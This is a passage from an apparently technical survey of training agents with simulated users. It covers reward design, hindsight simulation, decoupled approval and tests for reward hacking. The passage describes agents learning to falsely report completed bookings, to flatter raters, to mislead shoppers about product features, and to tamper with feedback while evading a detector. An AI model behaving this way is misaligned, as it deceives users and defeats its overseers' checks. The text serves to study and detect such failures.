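Phan and colleagues avoid both by training the two models separately. They first train the simulated user with a reward $R_{\text{sim}}$ that scores only how realistically it behaves. They then freeze it and train the agent with a reward $R_{\text{agent}}$ that scores only whether the agent did its task.

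Part of the simulated user's training covers behaviour that helpful assistants rarely show. Phan and colleagues derived 13 such patterns from conversations in which people had written down what they were thinking. These include hiding the criteria for judging the result, gradually raising demands, and refusing to answer clarifying questions. The realism reward scores whether the simulated user shows the chosen behaviour at a suitable moment, sounds natural, and stays consistent with the facts of its task.

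In the comparison with real customers on τ-bench, frontier models acting as simulated users made the tasks too easy. Two small Qwen models with no training for the role made them 15 to 16 points too hard, so a stubborn simulator isn't necessarily realistic. All the simulators trained for the role, including MIMESIS, came within 10.3 points of the results with real customers.

Agents trained with MIMESIS then did better across eight environments than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. This held for each of nine test simulators that had no part in training, which is the kind of evidence Wang, Yuan and colleagues' experiment lacked. But the nine simulators were still models and could share behaviors that people don't have.

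An optional addition weakens the separation. Before each message, MIMESIS writes a private thought about the agent's last reply. A separate model call, the coach, turns these thoughts and the user's next messages into notes on how the agent could have served the user better, and the notes guide the agent's training word by word. Scores improved with all nine test users. But MIMESIS writes its thoughts after reading the agent's text, so if it accepts a false claim, the coach could write an approving note. The database check would still give the failed booking 0, but the coaching might teach the agent that it had handled the customer well.

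## Combining the user's verdict with outside checks

A database can show that the Boston flight moved to Thursday, but not whether the agent was brusque, asked four questions when one was enough, or wrote in a style the customer dislikes. Only the user knows these things, so a designer who can reliably check the outcome may still want the simulated user's verdict. For some tasks, such as comforting people in RLVER, there is little else to base the reward on.

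Most tasks involve some things a user can judge and others that need an outside check. The simulated user can score the former, such as tone, effort and preferences, while the check scores the rest. How well this works depends on what the designer asks the user and how the program turns the answers into one number.

### UserVille's three reward terms

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) divided the scoring this way in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, using an environment called UserVille. Their agent, Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct, either finds the functions in a codebase that need changing to fix a reported fault or searches a collection of documents for the answer to an obscure question. Before training, a language model makes each request vague, shortening the software requests from an average of 194 words to 11. The simulated user, GPT-5-Nano, has the full request, and the agent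 can ask it questions.

Each simulated user also has one of 20 preferences about those questions. For example, some users want short questions, some answer only multiple-choice questions, and some don't want any. The agent trains on 12 of the preferences. The other eight, such as wanting questions in Italian or without commas, appear only in tests.

The reward is the sum of three terms:

$$R = R_{\text{prod}} + R_{\text{proact}} + R_{\text{pers}}.$$

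| Term | What it measures | Who computes it | Bonus and deductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity | Whether the agent did the task | A check against the correct functions or answer | None |
| Proactivity | How much work the agent's questions cause | The simulated user, which sorts each question by effort | +0.05 if every question is easy; −0.1 for each one the user can't answer; −0.5 for each one that would require research |
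| Personalization | Whether the agent followed the user's preference | The simulated user for 14 preferences and code for four; two make no demands | +0.05 for full compliance; deductions that vary by preference, such as −1 for asking a user who wants no questions |

A question counts as easy if the full request contains the answer. The simulated user therefore compares the question with a fixed text, so the agent has less room to persuade it than if it rated its general satisfaction. The simulated user never rates whether the task is done, so the agent can't earn task credit by claiming success. Favourable verdicts add at most 0.1 to the reward. The deductions are larger, so an agent that learned to sway the simulated user would gain most by making a burdensome question look easy.

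The formula for the advantage clips each rollout's total to between 0 and 1. A rollout that fails the task therefore gets 0 whether or not it pesters the user, and a perfect result gets 1 with or without the two bonuses. The deductions matter most when the agent has done the task well, because there is more reward to deduct from.

#### What each term contributed

Sun and colleagues trained versions of the agent with one or both of the user terms removed. The table gives scores out of 100 on finding functions. The effort score is the share of sessions that required little work from the user, and a wrong answer given without asking anything lowers the score. The preference score covers only sessions in which the agent asked a question.

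| Reward used in training | Task | Effort | Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 38.6 | 43.7 | 69.1 |
| Task only | 56.8 | 42.5 | 57.4 |
| Task and preferences | 53.4 | 37.8 | 94.2 |
| Task and effort | 55.5 | 87.2 | 47.3 |
| All three | 56.3 | 75.6 | 89.3 |

Training on the task alone improved the task score as much as training on all three reward terms, so including the user's verdicts barely affected that score. But training on the task alone made the agent worse at following preferences than it was before training. When a user wanted questions in JSON, a data format, an agent trained without the preference term went from complying nearly always to complying about 30% of the time.

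The two user terms also conflict. The effort score was almost 12 points higher without the preference term, probably because some preferences, such as wanting at least three questions, make it harder to ask only easy ones.

Removing the effort term made the agent ask more and more questions that the user couldn't answer or would have had to research. In preliminary runs without bonuses or deductions, the agent asked 4.65 questions per task, and 51% of them were good. Adding the deductions reduced the number of questions to 0.81 per task, of which 90% were good. With both the deductions and the bonus, the agent asked 1.10 questions per task, and 93% were good.

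GPT-5-Nano was the simulated user in both training and the main tests, so some of the gain could have been specific to it. Sun and colleagues therefore repeated the test with four other models as the user. The effort score ranged from 74.9 to 89.5 and the preference score from 83.3 to 95.9. Neither showed a collapse like the one *LOGIGEN* found when it changed the simulated customer. However, all five models came from OpenAI.

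#### What people made of the agent

Thirty-three people with programming experience then used three agents to fix bugs over 300 sessions. They gave the trained agent an overall score of 3.75, against 3.45 for the starting model and 3.79 for GPT-5. The trained agent resolved 71% of the problems and the starting model 70%, so the higher rating came mostly from how it dealt with people.

The study also exposed two weaknesses in the reward. The trained agent asked people more high-effort questions than the other two agents, although it had asked almost none in simulation. Sun and colleagues attribute this partly to a gap between simulated and real effort. Participants also complained that the agent claimed to have verified fixes when the tests could not run. The model had a similar fault before training, so training may not have caused it, but none of the reward's three terms discouraged it.

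UserVille also has an advantage over real life because the simulated user's preference is written in its prompt. *TellOnce* (2026), a study of coding agents that learn from corrections, tested how well simulated users could stand in for five AI researchers. At 357 moments when a researcher had corrected the agent, the simulated user's feedback recovered the preference behind the correction 66.8% of the time. A developer who wants to reward an agent for pleasing particular people should therefore test the user's half of the score against those people too.

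### Adding, multiplying and penalizing

Adding the scores works tolerably in UserVille because the simulated user answers narrow questions. It works badly if the designer asks the simulated user for general approval. Suppose the booking tool fails, and the simulated user gives an approval $a$ of 0.9 to a false claim of success and 0.2 to an honest report of the failure. A database check gives $q = 0$ in both cases. The table also includes a successful booking, with $q = 1$ and $a = 0.9$, for comparison.

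| Rule | Successful booking | Honest report of failure | False claim | What the program needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval alone, $a$ | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.90 | The user's rating |
| Equal-weight sum, $(q+a)/2$ | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.45 | The rating and a check of the outcome |
| Product, $qa$ | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | The same |
| Product, minus 0.5 for a false claim | 0.90 | 0 | −0.50 | The same, plus a test of whether the agent's report matches the outcome |

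Adding the user's approval to the outside check still rewards lying. In ordinary GRPO, giving approval a smaller weight doesn't help when every booking in a group fails. All the rollouts score 0 on the check, so only approval varies, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels its weight. With a weight of 1%, a false claim of success would get a reward of 0.009 and an honest report 0.002, but one false claim grouped with three honest reports would still get an advantage of +1.73. The weight has an effect only in groups where some bookings succeed and others fail, or if the designer drops the division, as Dr. GRPO does.

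*GDPO* (2026) instead normalizes each reward separately within the group before adding them, because a plain sum can hide differences between rollouts. For example, a check of 1 with an approval of 0 gives the same sum as a check of 0 with an approval of 1. This helps balance several goals that are all worth pursuing. But in a group of failed bookings, the check again contributes nothing because every rollout scores 0 on it, while approval still counts in full.

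Multiplying the two scores removes the reward for lying about a failed booking. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* uses a similar rule to train a simulator. It multiplies a quality score of 0 or 1 by the sum of the rewards for coverage, naturalness and proper endings. The naturalness reward comes from a model that classifies messages as simulated or real, and the simulator earns it when its messages pass as real. If the conversation fails the quality test, the simulator earns nothing, even if its messages pass as real.

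However, the product, like the database check alone, gives an honest report of failure no more reward than a lie. Subtracting 0.5 for a false claim gives the agent a reason to be honest. In the group with three honest reports, the false claim now gets an advantage of −1.73 and each honest report gets +0.58.

#### Detecting the false claim

To apply the penalty, the program needs a narrow judge like the one described earlier, which only compares the agent's final message with the record.

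The judge need not be very accurate. If it flags a share $d$ of false claims and a share $f$ of honest reports, their average rewards are $-0.5d$ and $-0.5f$, so honest reports earn more whenever $d$ is greater than $f$. With the same penalty added to the equal-weight sum, they would earn more only if $d$ exceeded $f$ by more than 0.7. But the judges in Advani's study tended to score false claims above honest failures. If a judge did the same here, $d$ would not exceed $f$ at all, so a developer should test the judge on both kinds of report before training.

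The penalty also has to cover cases where the airline's policy forbids the change, since a lie can then pass the database check. With $q = 1$, the product equals the approval, so the agent earns 0.9 for saying that the change went through and 0.2 for explaining the rule. Subtracting 0.5 for the lie still leaves 0.4, which is more than the agent earns for explaining the rule. Replacing the entire reward with −0.5 whenever the agent's report contradicts the record is safer. The training code must also allow negative rewards, since clipping like UserVille's would turn −0.5 into 0.

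Designers can also keep the user's opinion out of the reward and use it only for coaching, as Phan and colleagues do. Those who want to keep the rating can instead change what the user knows when giving it, or which message the user rates.

### Hindsight simulation

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) has the simulated user experience the outcome before judging the agent. The main setting is an online shop that offers three products. The chatbot can see the products' features, but the customer can't. The customer has one firm requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and in some versions also wants the lowest price.

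The simulated customer talks to the chatbot and then buys one product or nothing. In ordinary training, the customer judges the service at that point. With hindsight simulation, it first learns something about the outcome, such as whether the television has 8K resolution. To give feedback, the customer deals with the chatbots of two stores and says which service was more satisfactory. The researchers collected 10,000 training comparisons for each kind of shop or service and used them either to train a reward model for PPO or to train the agent directly with DPO.

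They also computed the true benefit to the customer. It is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the purchase lacks the required feature. Otherwise, it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction converted to a scale from −1 to 1.

| Training | Satisfaction before the outcome is known | True benefit |
|---|---|---|
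| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, hindsight | 0.41 | +0.18 |
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, hindsight | 0.35 | +0.18 |

The agent trained on immediate feedback left customers very satisfied, even though they would have been better off buying nothing. In one example, the agent claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. A developer who looked only at satisfaction would have chosen this agent over the one trained with hindsight.

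#### Why hindsight weakens the agent's influence

Liang and colleagues compare two estimates of how well things will turn out for the user. In simplified notation, they are

$$V_{\text{foresight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid z)}\big[U(s,z)\big],\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P(\cdot\mid w)}\big[U(s,z)\big].$$

Here $s$ is the state of the world after the conversation, $z$ is the user's state of mind, and $U(s,z)$ is the benefit the user can then expect. In the first estimate, $s$ comes from the user's beliefs $b$, which the agent's words can distort. In the second, it comes from a world model $P$, a program that predicts outcomes from its own information $w$. If the designer keeps the conversation out of $w$, the agent can't influence the prediction. $U$ still depends on $z$ because a misled customer buys the wrong television, and the feedback should reflect that.

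The world model can therefore be inaccurate without giving the agent a reason to lie. An experiment supports this. Llama-3.1-70B normally played the customer and predicted the outcomes. When the small agent's own base model made the predictions instead, PPO training still reached a true benefit of +0.12.

The customer also has to look far enough ahead. Liang and colleagues prove that judging after $N$ steps leaves an error in the comparison of at most

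$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards and $r_{\max}-r_{\min}$ is the range of the reward at one step. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a range of 1, the limit is 3.1 after ten steps and 0.05 after fifty. But long predictions accumulate mistakes. Li and colleagues cite models that predict the next state of simple text environments with about 99% accuracy. If the errors were independent, a fifty-step prediction would be entirely correct only 61% of the time.

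#### The test with people, and what hindsight leaves out

Two hundred people then shopped with versions of Llama-3-8B trained by DPO. They initially rated the agent trained on immediate feedback 3.74 out of 5 and the one trained with hindsight 3.69. After learning whether their purchase met the requirement, they lowered the first agent's rating to 2.65, while the second's barely changed, at 3.71. With the first agent, 64% regretted their decision, compared with 23% with the second. The agent trained on immediate feedback had therefore learned to mislead real people, not just simulated customers.

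The method would be simple to apply to the airline case because the training program can read the outcome from the database. Before asking for the rating, the program would tell the simulated customer that no Thursday booking exists. The customer should then rate the false claim below the honest report, but the designer would have to check that it does.

The customer can't object to an outcome that stays hidden, though. In one example, the agent trained with hindsight told a customer that a $950 dishwasher was the only one with adjustable racks, when a $770 model had them too. A customer who learns only that the racks adjust has no reason to complain. Liang and colleagues also tested a version that reveals all the relevant information, which is possible in a simulated shop but often not in a real one.

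For a task like RLVER's, a model would have to guess how the person felt a week later. That is much harder to predict than the features of a television, and the designer would again rely on a language model's opinion about feelings.

*Future-as-Label* (2026) avoids simulated outcomes by training a model to forecast events that have already happened. It gives the model only information available by the forecast date and computes the reward from the real result. This works because the forecast doesn't change the event. But an airline customer's outcome depends on what the agent booked, so past records can't supply the outcome of a new conversation.

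### Decoupled approval

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, keep the rater but ask about something the agent didn't do. In each situation $s$, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out the action $a$ and asks the rater about the other, the query $k$. The update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\tilde d\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k\mid s),\qquad \tilde d = \delta(s,k) + c_{s'}.$$

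The step size is $\alpha$, and $\delta(s,k)$ is the rater's true approval of the query. The distortion $c_{s'}$ depends on the new situation $s'$ that the agent's action produced. For example, the action might have put the rater in a generous mood. Because the agent drew $a$ and $k$ independently, the average update splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big].$$

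The last factor is zero because the probabilities of all the actions must add up to one. The distortion therefore drops out on average, and the agent learns from the true approval alone.

Suppose the agent can write a plain reply worth 0.5 or a flattering one worth 0.4, and reading the flattering reply adds 0.3 to whatever the user rates next. If the user rates the reply it has just read, the flattering reply scores 0.7 and the plain one 0.5. Under decoupled approval, the user instead rates a reply sampled independently of the one it read. If the agent flatters half the time, the average rating of either reply rises by 0.15, so the plain reply scores 0.65 and the flattering one 0.55, which preserves the true difference of 0.1.

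Uesato and colleagues tested the method mainly in a 3D game in which an agent collects apples. The game stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push. An ordinary agent tampered with the blocks in 78% of episodes. Learning from approval of single actions, without regard to later rewards, reduced this to 26% with one algorithm and 18% with another. Decoupling reduced these rates to 12% and 6%. An agent whose reward didn't depend on the blocks still disturbed them in 6% of episodes, presumably by accident.

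They also used a trained detector to penalize tampering. It flagged 98% of episodes from an agent that hadn't trained against it. But an agent that did train against it learned to move the blocks a little at a time, and ended up tampering in 84% of episodes. An agent would have the same incentive to evade a detector of false claims if undetected lies earned a high reward, which is a reason to combine such a detector with the product rule rather than the sum.

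#### What it would take in a conversation

To use decoupled approval in a conversation, the agent would draw two messages at each turn and send one, and the user would rate the other. The user replies only to the message it received, so it has to imagine what the other would have led to, which Uesato and colleagues acknowledge makes approval harder to give. A single rating at the end would not work, because it covers only the messages the agent sent. The designer needs a rating at every turn, and the user must give a useful question credit in advance for the information it would bring.

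A simulated user makes part of this easier, because the program can copy it before the agent's message arrives. The copy can then rate the unsent message without having read the one the agent sends. Earlier messages may still raise the copy's ratings, but this does no harm if they raise the ratings of all possible replies equally.

A larger difficulty is that the rater has to read the unsent message, which can itself be persuasive. If the message falsely states that the Thursday flight is confirmed, the rater may believe it and give it 0.9. Uesato and colleagues call actions that raise their own ratings self-aggrandizing, and their proof excludes them. Lies and flattery in conversations often work this way. Decoupling could stop an early compliment from inflating the ratings of later messages, but the rater would still need the booking record to recognize a false claim.

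## Testing a training run for reward hacking

A developer can't tell from a training log whether the reward is rising for the right reason, so they need tests that aren't used in training. They run some of these before training, some at each checkpoint (a saved copy of the agent's weights), and some at the end.

### Planting failures before training

Before training, the developer can measure how often the scorer approves of work known to be bad. For example, the developer can take a conversation in which the booking tool failed and write several endings. In one, the agent reports the failure. In others, it claims that the change went through, confidently states a wrong price, or praises the customer warmly and does nothing. The simulated user reads each version with the same hidden goal, and the developer records its rating or whether it sends the stop signal.

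Under GRPO, the share of planted failures that outscore their honest counterparts is more useful than the share that win high approval. A simulated user that gives the false claim 0.5 and the honest report 0.2 trains the agent to lie, even though both scores are low. With 100 pairs of each kind, the margin of error is at most about 10 percentage points.

In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) deliberately caused failures by restricting the agent. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on τ²-bench in 12 configurations, four of which severely limited message length, steps or errors. Those four completed about 5% of their tasks, and the other eight about 65%. A language model then rated the conversations as a shopper would, without seeing the task or the tool calls. One of the restricted agents stopped after six steps and completed no tasks, yet its average rating of 4.87 out of 7 tied for the highest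 of the twelve. Human readers gave it 4.64, the second-highest average. Its conversations ended partway through the task, but each turn seemed helpful.

A scorer that agrees with people can still miss failures. In the same study, two models' ratings correlated with the human readers' ratings at 0.85 and 0.83. But the readers rated 40 of 150 conversations as satisfying, and 23 of those 40 (57.5%) had failed, almost exactly the failure rate of the whole sample. A scorer could therefore correlate with human ratings much more closely than Naous and colleagues found, and that would still not show that it recognises failure.

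A judge that read the goal and the tool calls did better. Of the conversations it accepted, 20.0% had failed, compared with 40.2% of all conversations. But Advani's judges also had the tool results and still preferred false claims to honest reports of failure, so testing with planted false claims is still needed even when a judge has a good overall record.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted faults in the judge instead. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on single-turn tasks with a judge that gave extra reward for a known trick, such as self-praise or certain words. The model learned the trick in six of eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. On both datasets, it started sooner when the trick was more closely associated with good answers early in training. The model learned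 the trick in only three runs per dataset, but the pattern is another reason to expect padding to spread before false claims do.

Planted failures cover only the failures the developer thinks of. During training, the model may also learn more persuasive wording than the developer's, so it is worth repeating the test with bad conversations from later checkpoints.

### Plotting two curves during training

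At regular intervals, the developer runs the latest checkpoint on a fixed set of tasks that training doesn't use. The developer scores these conversations with both the training reward and an outside score that isn't being optimized. If the simulated user's approval is the reward, the database check can be the outside score. If the database check is the reward, the outside score has to cover what the check leaves out, such as whether the agent reports its failures honestly. Where no check is possible, a stronger judge or a panel of judges can provide the outside score. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 that counts a criterion as met only if all three agree that it is.

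Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer medical questions. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward by checking each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much per token, both graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. Both scores rose until about step 240, when Claude's score peaked at 31.2%. Claude's score then declined, averaging 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%. In a second run, on scientific questions, Claude's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%.

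The distance between the curves means little, because a lenient judge gives higher scores throughout. But constant leniency can't make one curve fall while the other rises, so that pattern suggests the agent is gaming the scorer. The outside judge could instead be penalizing a style that the agent is adopting, so Yang and colleagues also examined answers from late in training and found mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists.

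When the curves diverge, the developer can return to an earlier checkpoint or change the reward. Yang and colleagues scored each group of answers on a random half of its criteria, which made fixed tricks less reliable. On the scientific questions, this reduced the fall after the peak from 21.5 points to 16.4. An outside score taken only at the end, like Naous and colleagues' WildBench result, can't show whether an earlier checkpoint was better.

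Judges are least reliable when two checkpoints are nearly equal, as neighbouring checkpoints usually are. Bodhwani and colleagues had a judge compare 25 agents. The judge preferred the worse agent in 0.9% of pairs whose success rates differed by at least 10 points, and in 31% of pairs with a smaller difference. Averaging four judges also gave 31%, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes.

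#### When both curves rise

Both curves rise when training succeeds, but they can also rise when the two scorers share a blind spot. Wang, Hao and colleagues trained one model with a bonus for self-praise, and its score on a strict test of instruction following fell from 31.7 to 23.7. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of answers, its score rose from 10.3 to 10.5. A model trained without the bonus scored 8.5 there, so a developer who relied on Arena-Hard would have kept the wrong model. The researchers suspect that the Arena-Hard judge favored the same patterns the bonus had rewarded.

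The standard safety tests had a different blind spot. They missed manipulation in Williams and colleagues' agents because they never put the agents in the relevant situations. The best protection against a shared blind spot is to test the agent on tasks that resemble the training tasks, using an outside score based on different evidence, such as the database.

### An invented run with four checkpoints

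The numbers in this table are invented. The airline agent trains on approval from simulated users, and each checkpoint is tested on 400 conversations. Audited success means the final database is correct. A false completion is a conversation in which the agent reports a change the database doesn't contain.

| Step | Average approval | Audited success | False completions, share of all conversations | False completions, share of failed conversations |
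|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.62 | 48% | 2% | 4% |
| 200 | 0.71 | 57% | 3% | 7% |
| 300 | 0.80 | 58% | 9% | 21% |
| 400 | 0.88 | 51% | 24% | 49% |

Step 200 is the checkpoint to keep. Audited success is one point higher at step 300, but that difference is well within the noise, with a standard error of about 3.5 points. False completions tripled between the two checkpoints, from 12 conversations to 36, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Choosing by approval alone would lead to step 400, where the agent falsely reports success in half of its failures.

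A warning was already visible at step 300, when approval had risen by 0.09 and success had hardly moved. A developer who waited for success to fall would have noticed the problem only at step 400. The last column of the table is useful because false completions could become rarer overall even as the agent misreports a larger share of its failures. This can happen because an agent that succeeds more often has fewer failures to misreport.

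The best of several noisy scores tends to overstate how good that checkpoint is, so the developer should measure the chosen checkpoint again on new tasks.

### Auditing conversations against the tool logs

The database check finds failures automatically, but an auditor still has to compare the agent's claims with the records. The auditor lists every claim that a tool log could confirm, such as a changed booking or a quoted price, and marks each one as supported, contradicted or absent from the log. Ideally, the auditor doesn't know how much approval the conversation received.

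If a share $p$ of conversations contains a false claim, a random sample of $n$ conversations includes at least one with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. For this to reach 95%,

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

With $p = 0.02$ the result is 148.3, so the audit needs 149 conversations. It needs 59 if the rate is 5% and 299 if the rate is 1%. If the rate is 2% but the auditor overlooks one false claim in five, the auditor will detect false claims in only 1.6% of conversations, so the audit needs 186.

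Finding no false claims in an audit of 149 conversations is good evidence that the rate is below about 2%, but not that it is zero. The sample is also too small to measure the rate, since even one false claim in 149 conversations would be compatible with anything from almost 0% to 3.7%. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 2% rate from a 4% rate, the developer would need more than 1,100 conversations from each checkpoint.

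Auditing only failed conversations can save work. At step 200 of the invented run, 3% of all conversations contain a false completion, so an auditor would need 99 random conversations to have a 95% chance of finding one. Among failed conversations the rate is 7%, so 42 are enough. This shortcut misses lies in conversations that pass the database check, such as a false claim to have made a change that the policy forbids.

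The developer should also read the highest-scoring conversations, as *Doctor-R1* did. Reading them can reveal a new trick but not how common it is, because they aren't a random sample. Checking only conversations that broke off early would miss most failures. In Bodhwani and colleagues' comparison of 25 agents, 96.5% of the 1,485 failed conversations ended normally.

### Swapping the simulated user

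To test for simulator exploitation, the developer replaces the simulated user with one from another model family and keeps the tasks and the outside scoring the same. If the score holds with the training simulator but drops with the new one, the agent may have learned habits that work only on the training simulator. In *LOGIGEN*'s temperature experiment, the agent's decline appeared only when a different model played the customer.

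However, a new simulated user can make the tasks harder for any agent. When Bodhwani and colleagues replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5.4 as the customer, the average success rate of the same agent configurations fell from 32% to 21%, although none had been trained against either simulator. The effect can also be small. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, an agent based on GPT-5.5 scored nearly the same whichever model played the user, with standard deviations of 2.2 and 1.4 points on the two success measures.

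A drop is therefore hard to interpret until the untrained agent has also been tested with the new simulated user. Suppose the hypothetical agent succeeded 40% of the time with the original user before training and 57% at step 200, and the step-200 agent scores 45% with the new user. If the untrained agent scores 28% with the new user, training still adds 17 points and the new user is just harder. If it scores 38%, the gain has shrunk to 7 points, which suggests that the agent learned to exploit the original simulator.

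The new simulated user should behave differently as well as run on a different model. When Bodhwani and colleagues varied the simulated customer's personality across six types, including impatient and anxious, average success on retail tasks fell from 47% to 27%.

### Testing with people

Several simulated users can still share habits that people lack. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), agents caused 48.9% of the failures with simulated users, whereas people caused 62.2% of the failures when they were the users. A test with simulators alone can therefore miss many of the problems people run into. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* reports that models also often rate agents more favourably than people do.

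Suh and colleagues (May 2026) examined how far tests with people, a benchmark and other simulators agree. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO, changing only the simulated user. Every simulated user came from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct:

- a basic role-play user, which followed a prompt
- a role-play user whose conversations opened with a real person's message
- the same with varied personas
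- a user fine-tuned on real users' messages from WildChat

Two separate judge models supplied the reward in every run, so the study tests how the choice of simulated user affects training and doesn't test approval as a reward.

In the test with people, 283 participants each wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. They compared two agents side by side for at least five turns, and the conversation continued from the reply they preferred. At least 90 people compared each pair of agents, making at least 450 choices per pair.

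The second test was WildBench, where three models that had not served as training judges voted on each checklist item. In the third test, the agents talked to five simulated users, and the training judges scored the conversations. One of the five was new to all the agents and had been trained on a later collection of WildChat messages.

The table shows win rates for the first-named agent, with ties counted as half a win and 95% intervals in brackets. The last column gives the two agents' scores out of 100 with the new simulated user.

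| Agents compared, by training user | People | WildBench | Judges' scores with the new user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-play against untrained | 50.6% (46.5–54.9) | 55.4% (52.7–58.1) | 73.0 against 61.1 |
| Fine-tuned against untrained | 58.1% (54.3–61.8) | 68.4% (65.8–71.0) | 82.8 against 61.1 |
| Fine-tuned against basic role-play | 57.3% (53.4–61.1) | 63.9% (61.2–66.6) | 82.8 against 73.0 |

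The agent trained with the fine-tuned user came out ahead in all three tests. Results for the agent trained with the basic role-play user were more mixed. It gained 20 points, from 68.5 to 88.5, when tested with the user it had trained with, and 11.9 points over the untrained agent when tested with the new user. It was only slightly ahead on WildBench, and people showed no clear preference for it.

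These measures use different scales, but the apparent benefit was largest in the test most like training. The gain with the new user may have persisted partly because the training judges still did the scoring, so any habit they rewarded during training would keep earning points. A developer can test whether the model exploits the simulator by changing the simulated user, but has to change the scorer as well to detect whether the model exploits the judge.

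The human and WildBench results may differ less than they appear to, since their intervals overlap. A study of this size could easily miss a true win rate of 53%. People also did only writing tasks, and on WildBench the fine-tuned user's advantage over basic role-play was largest in creative writing, at 12.9 points. It had no significant advantage in mathematics or coding, so the preference people showed may not hold for those tasks.

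Suh and colleagues conclude that agents trained with role-play users don't generalise to other simulators. That is a little strong, because even the agent trained with the basic user kept more than half its gain with the new user. But testing it only with the basic user would have hidden its weakness. In that test, it scored 88.5 and the agent trained with the fine-tuned user scored 88.7, while with the new user it was almost 10 points behind. The new user was trained similarly to the fine-tuned one, which may have widened that gap.

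The study also trained a baseline agent to write single replies to real conversation histories, without any simulated user. This agent met 61.0% of WildBench's requirements, compared with 61.5% for the agent trained with the fine-tuned user and 53.6% for the one trained with basic role-play. WildBench suits the baseline agent because the benchmark also asks for single replies, and the study didn't test that agent with people. Still, without such a baseline, a developer could credit the simulated conversations with a gain that simpler training would have provided.

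The intervals don't cover variation between training runs, since each set-up had only one run for each size of agent. Repeating the experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter agent gave the same ranking of simulated users on WildBench, so the result is less likely to be due to a lucky run.

People's preferences are also a form of approval, and in Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment, people approved of the misleading agent until they learned what they had bought. A study of the airline agent should therefore give people a booking to change, ask them what they believe happened before showing them the result, and compare their answers with the database.
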